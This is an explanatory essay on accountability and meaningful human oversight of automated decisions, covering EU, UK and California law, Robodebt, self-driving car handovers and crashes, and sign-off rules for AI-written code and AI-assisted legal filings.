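The score itself is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an agency can breach it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The German court had serious doubts about the exception for decisions authorised by national law, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU added that a law authorising automated decisions must itself provide for human intervention and a right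 to challenge the decisions.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, noted that it is less clear that a score is a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on how lenders use its score, which could be a decision when one bank follows it almost automatically and only a piece of information when another weighs it against payslips. But the ruling places the duty to explain on the company that has the explanation, which a rule aimed only at lenders would not do.

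### What counts as an explanation

In a 2025 case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the CJEU explained what such a company must disclose. An Austrian operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court enforcing that ruling wanted to know what this meant in practice.

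The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. For example, the company might say that the program would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could understand it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

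This gives her something to contest. She can show that she has lived there for three years, or ask why a good score led to a refusal. But such an explanation doesn't show that it is fair to count length of residence, and a customer who learns that the program used correct data may have no further argument under Article 22.

### The UK and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, set out in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*. As of 28 January 2026, these articles were not yet generally in force. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a decision that a clerk merely clicks to approve should still count as solely automated. Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

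In other respects the UK rules are looser. A company using ordinary personal data no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, as long as it informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The near-prohibition now applies mainly to sensitive data. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out token checks or to approve weak ones.

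California's rule is narrower but more specific about what the human must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel records and witness interviews. If the human cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee receives written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

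| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | The same | Discipline and dismissal of employees |
| Full automation | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Prohibited |
| Test of human involvement | Whether the decision is "solely" automated | Whether involvement is "meaningful" | Whether a human corroborated an output on which the employer primarily relied |
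| What the person can obtain | Explanation, human intervention, a chance to contest | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | Notice and a description of her data |

The California law took two years of bargaining. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the state's union federation sponsored the 2026 bill and its Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

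Legislators weakened the bill as they revised it. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, one draft required an independent investigation whenever a system's output assisted a decision. A later California Legislature analysis shows that by June the duty applied only where the employer relied primarily on the output. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed the workers' right to sue. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law instead, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. CDF Labor Law, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), notes that the remedies include reinstatement, which would usually matter far more to a dismissed worker than the penalty.

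The change from investigating to corroborating may be the most important one. An investigator would start by asking whether the employee did anything wrong, while a reviewer who has to corroborate the machine's recommendation starts by looking for support, and most personnel files contain something unflattering. An employer could also avoid the duty by arguing that the system was only one factor among several. But the law lists the kinds of evidence the reviewer should use, so an inspector can ask to see that evidence.

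### Evidence that a person really decided

Courts have begun to ask for such evidence. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how Uber blocked drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff in Kraków reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

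To prove that a reviewer was really involved in a decision, an organisation can record which documents she opened, how long she spent on them and what reasons she gave. The reasons are better evidence if they mention facts about the applicant that the program did not have. The organisation should also record what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the program, because a manager who reverses every override has taken away their authority.

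A more direct test measures how much the recommendation changes the outcome. The bank could give its clerks closed files, each with a randomly assigned recommendation to approve or refuse. If the clerks approve 85% of the files marked "approve" and 15% of those marked "refuse", the recommendation determines the outcome in most cases. If the figures are 52% and 48%, the clerks are deciding mainly on the contents of the files. Because the files are closed, a false recommendation cannot harm any applicant.

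Public agencies more often report how many automated results their officials change. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the profile but did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk to victims of domestic violence, and a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia departed from the RisCanvi program's assessment of reoffending risk about 3% of the time.

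As with the approvals of Claude Code's requests, a low rate does not by itself show that the reviewers are careless. In the notation of the earlier model (*e* for the machine's error rate, *d* for the share of errors caught, *f* for the share of correct outputs wrongly changed):

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose Polish staff never changed a correct profile (*f* = 0). An override rate of 0.6% would then mean that they caught every error if the program was wrong in 0.6% of cases, but only 3% of the errors if it was wrong in 20% of cases. The rate also leaves out cases where officials get the result they want by changing the answers they type in.

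Because of a fault, a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for a time showed hotline workers some incorrect risk scores, which let researchers check whether the workers noticed errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. This pattern is good evidence that the workers were really involved in the decisions.

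The low rate in Poland was suspect for other reasons, as Panoptykon attributed it partly to lack of time and fear of criticism from supervisors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned the profiling.

An override rate does measure how much power the program has. If banks refuse nearly everyone with a low SCHUFA score, the score determines who gets a loan, however carefully each loan officer read the file. The CJEU used the figure to establish the effect on the applicant.

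### From the caseworker to the system designer

A person may also take part in every case after someone else has already made the important decision. In a 2002 article on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines, Bovens and Zouridis traced how discretion moved from street-level to system-level officials. They described a stage between the two, the screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials enter the facts and a computer guides them to the result. At the system level, the computer handles almost every case, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

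Suppose students who live away from home are legally entitled to a higher grant. A caseworker could judge whether a student who sleeps at her parents' house three nights a week qualifies. A designer has to set one rule for everyone, perhaps based on the student's registered address. Students in the same position then get the same answer, and no official can favour a friend. But no legislature voted to use the registered address, and the caseworker who meets a student harmed by that choice can no longer correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that designers fix such decisions in advance and rarely see the effects on individuals.

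A law that requires a person to be involved in each case can therefore miss the choice that matters most. *Designing for Responsibility*, a study of automated government decisions, offers a framework for examining the tasks of both the people who design a system and those who apply it, to see whether they have the knowledge, control and freedom that responsibility requires.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm one such choice can do. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency, while the tax office held annual totals from employers. When the two did not match, Centrelink's staff used to investigate selected cases and could obtain payroll records from employers. These investigations were slow, and the government wanted to recover more money.

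The new scheme divided a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as evidence of what they had earned in each. For example, a simplified benefit might pay $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full $500 for each of the other 13 fortnights.

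| Per fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $450 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850. The method gives the correct result for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but fails for casual and seasonal workers, who are especially likely to move on and off benefits.

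Staff applied the new approach by hand from July 2015, and an online system took over most of the work in 2016. Centrelink had previously started about 20,000 of these inquiries a year, and it was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. It no longer routinely asked employers for records, so recipients had to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes with payslips from several years before. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system used the average. Some people first learned of the debt from a collection agency because the letter had gone to an old address.

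The law required the government to establish a debt before recovering it, and the scheme reversed that burden of proof. Officials knew of the legal problem from the start. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. Early in 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan might need a change in the law. The proposal that then went to cabinet stated that no change was needed and did not mention averaging.

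Later warnings had little effect. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not use his rulings. An outside law firm also advised in 2018 that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a court case that a recipient, Deanna Amato, had brought. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

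A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. It found that Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. It also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office was investigating the scheme. Its 57 recommendations included a new legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

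This was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the program did not learn, anyone could check its arithmetic, and lawyers had predicted its flaw. Involving a person in each case would not have been enough to prevent the false debts, since staff who averaged incomes by hand in 2015 produced the same kind of debt. A caseworker could have protected recipients only if she had the payroll records or the authority to refuse to apply the formula.

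The people with that authority have faced few penalties. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. They included two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Penalties for those still in the service ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion, but the commission could not penalise those who had left. The code does not apply to ministers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

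Taxpayers have paid far more than any official. The government refunded the money it had collected, paid another A$112 million in a first class-action settlement, and agreed in September 2025 to pay A$475 million more.

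## Handing control back and forth: vehicles and aircraft

Handover is the transfer of control between an automated system and a person while the system is running. Someone who takes over a moving car may have only seconds to do it, while an official reviewing a benefit debt can take days. Taking control back is usually harder than switching the automation on, because the driver chooses when to switch it on, but the system tends to disengage just when driving has become difficult.

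### How a handover works

Suppose a car drives itself along a motorway while the person behind the wheel reads her email. A handover then has five steps:

1. The system reaches a limit. For example, roadworks have hidden the lane markings.
2. It warns her with a message and a sound.
3. It keeps driving while it waits for her to respond.
4. She looks up and works out how fast the car is going, what the traffic around her is doing and why the system needs her.
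5. She takes the wheel and acts. If she doesn't, a well-designed system slows the car down and stops it.

At 110 km/h a car covers 30.6 metres a second, so it travels about 306 metres during a ten-second handover. The system therefore has to identify the roadworks at least that far ahead, and further if the driver will then need to brake. If a lorry drops its load 50 metres ahead, the car reaches it in 1.6 seconds, so the system has to respond itself.

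Under UN Regulation 157, which sets international rules for automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop on its own. But in a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people travelling at about 110 km/h took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A car at that speed covers about 785 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers would probably react faster in an emergency, but someone who grabs the wheel at once may not yet understand what is happening around her.

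### Who watches the road

Regulators and manufacturers usually describe driving automation with six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who deals with the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
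| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | System |

The duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver must watch the road and spot the system's mistakes. The system need not alert her to them, so she may have to take over without warning. At level 3 she may look away, as long as she responds when the system prompts her to take over.

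Drivers can easily miss this difference because at both levels the car steers itself and they have little to do. As a level 2 system improves, it feels more like level 3, but the driver's duties stay the same.

### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find it so hard to supervise automation. *Ironies of Automation* dealt mainly with industrial plants, but it applies equally well to vehicles. She observed that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching a machine that rarely fails and taking over when it does.

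People are bad at both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and someone who has not been controlling the process has to find out its state before acting. She may also need more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, since their operators rarely get to practise.

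Car drivers usually get no such training. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with 17 people who use Full Self-Driving, a level 2 system made by Tesla. Several had it on for at least 90% of their driving, so they got at most a tenth of the manual driving practice they would have had without it.

### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

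Airline pilots do train for handovers, but their training can miss the kind they later face. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

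The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning then stopped because the measured airspeed was so low that the computer treated the data as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither co-pilot had practised flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

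Elish uses this crash to explain the moral crumple zone, a term borrowed from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. She argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and gave too little attention to how automation had shaped those errors. Automation had taken over most of the flying, then handed control back without warning in conditions the pilots had not practised.

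The pilots made serious mistakes, and they had more than four minutes in which they could physically have moved the controls differently, so they are an imperfect example of people with little control. But fair blame also requires that they knew what was happening, and a warning that stops when the danger gets worse makes that harder. The crew had only minutes to deal with a kind of failure that the designers of the warning and the training had years to think about.

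### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Vasquez had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

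The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, so it could not predict her path, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for a second at that point, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about three and a half metres away. No driver could have reacted in time, so the only effective safeguard was for Vasquez to notice Herzberg without the alert.

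Uber had weakened this safeguard. Its test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour on a laptop. In autumn 2017 the company gave both tasks to a single operator. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars and that a new tablet had made the recording easier. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving. The software made no allowance for jaywalkers, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met them. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit that ran the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

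Arizona had done little to make up for this. It let companies test vehicles with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the vehicle if necessary, and did not require them to apply to the state's transport department for permission.

The NTSB concluded that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the agency also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and the state's insufficient oversight.

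Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In March 2019 a county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and her office did not explain why, according to Jones Day (2019), a law firm. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune reported. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

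Uber had given Vasquez two jobs, watching the road and recording the system's behaviour, though the prosecutor said at the sentencing that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program. Her second job does not excuse her if the authorities were right, but her lawyers' account would make it harder to separate her distraction from the way Uber had organised the work.

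Vasquez had some control, because she could have looked up, but Uber's changes after the crash indicate how much control the company had. Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, installed cameras that detect when the operator looks away, and left Volvo's safety systems on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. One person's attention was a poor substitute for these measures, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

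### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame for another death between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a level 2 system that steers the car and controls its speed. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 100 km/h. It hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

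The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records what the two sides agreed on before the trial, much of which counts against McGee. He knew he was responsible for watching for stop signs. He had pressed the accelerator, which raised the speed above the 45 mph (72 km/h) that Autopilot allowed on that road. If he had been looking, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or about 11 seconds at his speed.

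The order also contains evidence against Tesla. In the manual, Tesla told owners to use Autopilot's steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but it let them switch the function on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 46 metres away. It showed only a visual alert, and McGee was looking at the floor.

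McGee's history with Autopilot counts against both him and Tesla. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut him out 23 times for not paying attention, which gave him plenty of warning that he was using the car badly. Often he pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla's systems recorded this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

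In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. It set compensation for the victims at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Tesla owes about $243 million in total, although the jury found McGee twice as responsible. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) commented that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver might not work with juries.

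Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

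The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

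The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the business case for reversing the verdict. The victims' side had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot where it was not suitable, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber answers that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. It also warns that companies will leave out new safety technology if adding some of it makes them liable for not adding more.

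The Chamber makes a good point about braking, and even one of the victims' experts did not claim that the brakes should definitely have triggered. Its argument is weaker for the other two features. General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver, so both features were possible, even if not yet customary. Tesla had also told owners not to use the steering function on roads like this one.

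Drivers without Autopilot also look for their phones, which further complicated the victims' case, and the victims' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without it. The jury had to decide whether Autopilot had made him more willing to take his eyes off the road. He testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

Legal procedure explains part of the difference between the two cases. In Tempe, prosecutors decided whom to charge, and once they had ruled out Uber, no jury compared the company's decisions with Vasquez's. In Florida, the victims chose to sue the manufacturer, and the jury had to assign each side a percentage of the responsibility. Vasquez was therefore the only one to face punishment in Tempe, while the Florida driver owed nothing under the verdict, though both had failed to watch the road.

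### What drivers expect the car to do

McGee's testimony raises the question of how other drivers react when a car behaves unexpectedly. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed 99 usable interviews out of 103 with users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. They searched the transcripts for passages where a driver mentioned a task, such as braking, near a word about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected, which is the tracking condition of meaningful human control applied to the driver alone.

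Adding up their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives the following totals. They count passages rather than drivers.

| What the driver expressed | Car behaved as expected | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had done something they did not expect. But the car had also done something unexpected in 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to take over. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast.

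Other drivers assumed that the car's decisions were better than their own. One said that it would move into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later, and that this happened too often to be a coincidence. This kind of trust is more worrying, because a driver who has learned that the car's odd decisions are usually right may wait to see what happens when one is wrong.

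Suryana and colleagues interviewed drivers but had no data from the cars, so they could not check whether drivers who felt ready to take over would have done so in time. They also recruited participants through social media, which may have attracted enthusiasts. Still, the interviews give good reason not to treat a driver's confidence as evidence that she is in control.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

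The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who answers for a self-driving vehicle before it crashes. Under the Act, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road. The Act divides the driver's traditional responsibilities among three parties:

- The **authorised self-driving entity** is the company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, that answers for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine it or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.
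- The **user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who could take control while the system is driving. She is immune from prosecution for the way the system drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. She still has to be fit to drive and must make sure that the car is insured.
- The **licensed operator** is the company that oversees journeys with no user-in-charge, such as trips in a driverless taxi, and has to deal with problems that arise on the way.

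The Act calls the request to take over a "transition demand". The system must give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare, keep driving safely during that time, and cope safely if she does not respond. Her immunity ends when the time runs out. The company is responsible if the car misses a speed-limit sign before then, but once she has taken the wheel, she is responsible for any sign she misses, as an ordinary driver would be.

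The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to think a vehicle can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. Drivers form their expectations partly from advertising. Before McGee bought his car, a Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, although there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations before it can take effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. It also said companies could run small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, no private motorist will have the user-in-charge's immunity before the second half of 2027.

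The handover problem remains wherever a person is still legally required to take over. When the transition period ends, a user-in-charge may have her hands on the wheel but not have noticed a motorcycle behind her. She is then legally the driver, although she may need several more seconds to drive well. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing how long ordinary people take to regain awareness and basing the transition period on the slower ones rather than the average.

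Driverless services don't hand control to the passenger, but the operator's staff may have to help from a control room. Someone supervising several vehicles through cameras has to work out which one has a problem and what is around it, so Bainbridge's ironies of automation apply to remote staff too.

The immunity would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both were responsible for watching the road. Drivers of level 2 cars in Britain must also watch the road, and they remain responsible for the driving no matter how much of it the car does.

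## Sign-off by a named person

In many professions, people take on responsibility by signing a document. A lawyer signs a court filing, a doctor signs a prescription, and a chief executive signs a certificate for the regulator.

Sign-off has three parts. A rule reserves a step for a named person. For example, a court won't accept a law firm's brief without a lawyer's signature. By signing, the signer certifies something specific and takes on a duty of care, so she must check the work as carefully as a competent professional would. If she doesn't, she can lose money, her office or her licence. The traveller's digital signature in the earlier example proved only that someone with the traveller's key had approved the text.

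Sign-off protects people only if the signer can refuse, can check the work, and answers to a body that can find out what she did and punish her. If she cannot refuse, her signature is a formality. If she can refuse but cannot check, she is trusting other people's work and may end up in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for failures she had little control over.

Organisations often appoint someone without giving them the power to act. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists "power to act" among four common barriers to responsible work on AI. She also cites a 1990s survey of America's largest companies. Most had adopted ethics policies, but they varied widely in whether they put those policies into practice.

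### Signing for code that an AI wrote

Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a contributor's name. The contributor adds this line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Maintainers, who look after parts of the kernel, add their own lines when they pass the change on.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the sign-off line because only humans can legally make that certification. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The May 2026 text of the same guidance also asks contributors to disclose AI help in a separate "Assisted-by" line that names the agent and the model version. It makes sense to keep the two lines apart, because naming the tool may help someone trace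 a bug but doesn't make the tool answerable for it.

The signature covers the code's origin rather than its quality, though. The duty to review comes from the AI guidance, and the signature doesn't show that anyone did the review. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for the policy, promised to document it but didn't commit to enforcing it. Maintainers do have informal sanctions, such as ignoring a contributor's patches. In 2021 they suspended contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there deliberately submitted flawed patches.

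Companies that sell coding tools assign responsibility by contract instead. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine tools. The providers generally let users own the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI requires users to evaluate output for accuracy. Anthropic caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Users of Replit and Cursor must cover certain losses they cause the company. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

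Nissenbaum objected to owners who disclaimed responsibility for their software. Here the user gets both ownership and responsibility, which looks fairer, but she may have had little chance to prevent the error. Treude notes that the terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, no matter how much the agent did alone. He finds this coherent when a person supervises closely, but less so when an agent makes a long series of changes.

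### Does an approval click discharge the duty?

Programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can approve before the change joins the main code. Farrag and Saber's preprint *Where Accountability Lives*, first posted in August 2026, compares the controls built into four coding tools with their providers' terms.

Under Cursor's terms, users are responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use. Cursor also offers a feature that rates the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a threshold the user has set. Its approval looks the same as a person's in the documented record.

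An approval click therefore does not end the user's responsibility. On the ordinary reading of such a contract, a user who delegates the evaluation still answers for it, even if she delegates it to the provider's own software. The click is also poor evidence that she did the work, because it looks the same whether or not she read the code. The code-hosting service GitHub keeps review events in its audit log for 180 days, and the entries do not distinguish an approval from a comment, so the log is not a lasting record of who approved a change.

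GitHub is stricter with its own coding agent, which cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. If a project requires approvals, approval from the person who gave the agent the task does not count either. But on 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer sign off on changes. This option is off by default.

Farrag and Saber studied published documents rather than programmers, and they found no dispute that depended on a missing record. Their finding that the record contains little still matters, because some developers interviewed about their review habits treated passing tests as a guarantee. A company could cheaply fix part of the problem by logging what the approver did, as a bank might for a clerk who reviews loans.

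### Lawyers and invented citations

Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research was not admitted to that court, so a colleague signed the brief. The colleague did not check the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

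Lawyers are well placed to prevent this, because they can look up a case in minutes and refuse to file a brief. They need to check even the output of specialised legal research systems. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which these systems produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A quick search for the case name can catch the invented citations, but someone has to read the judgment to catch the other two kinds.

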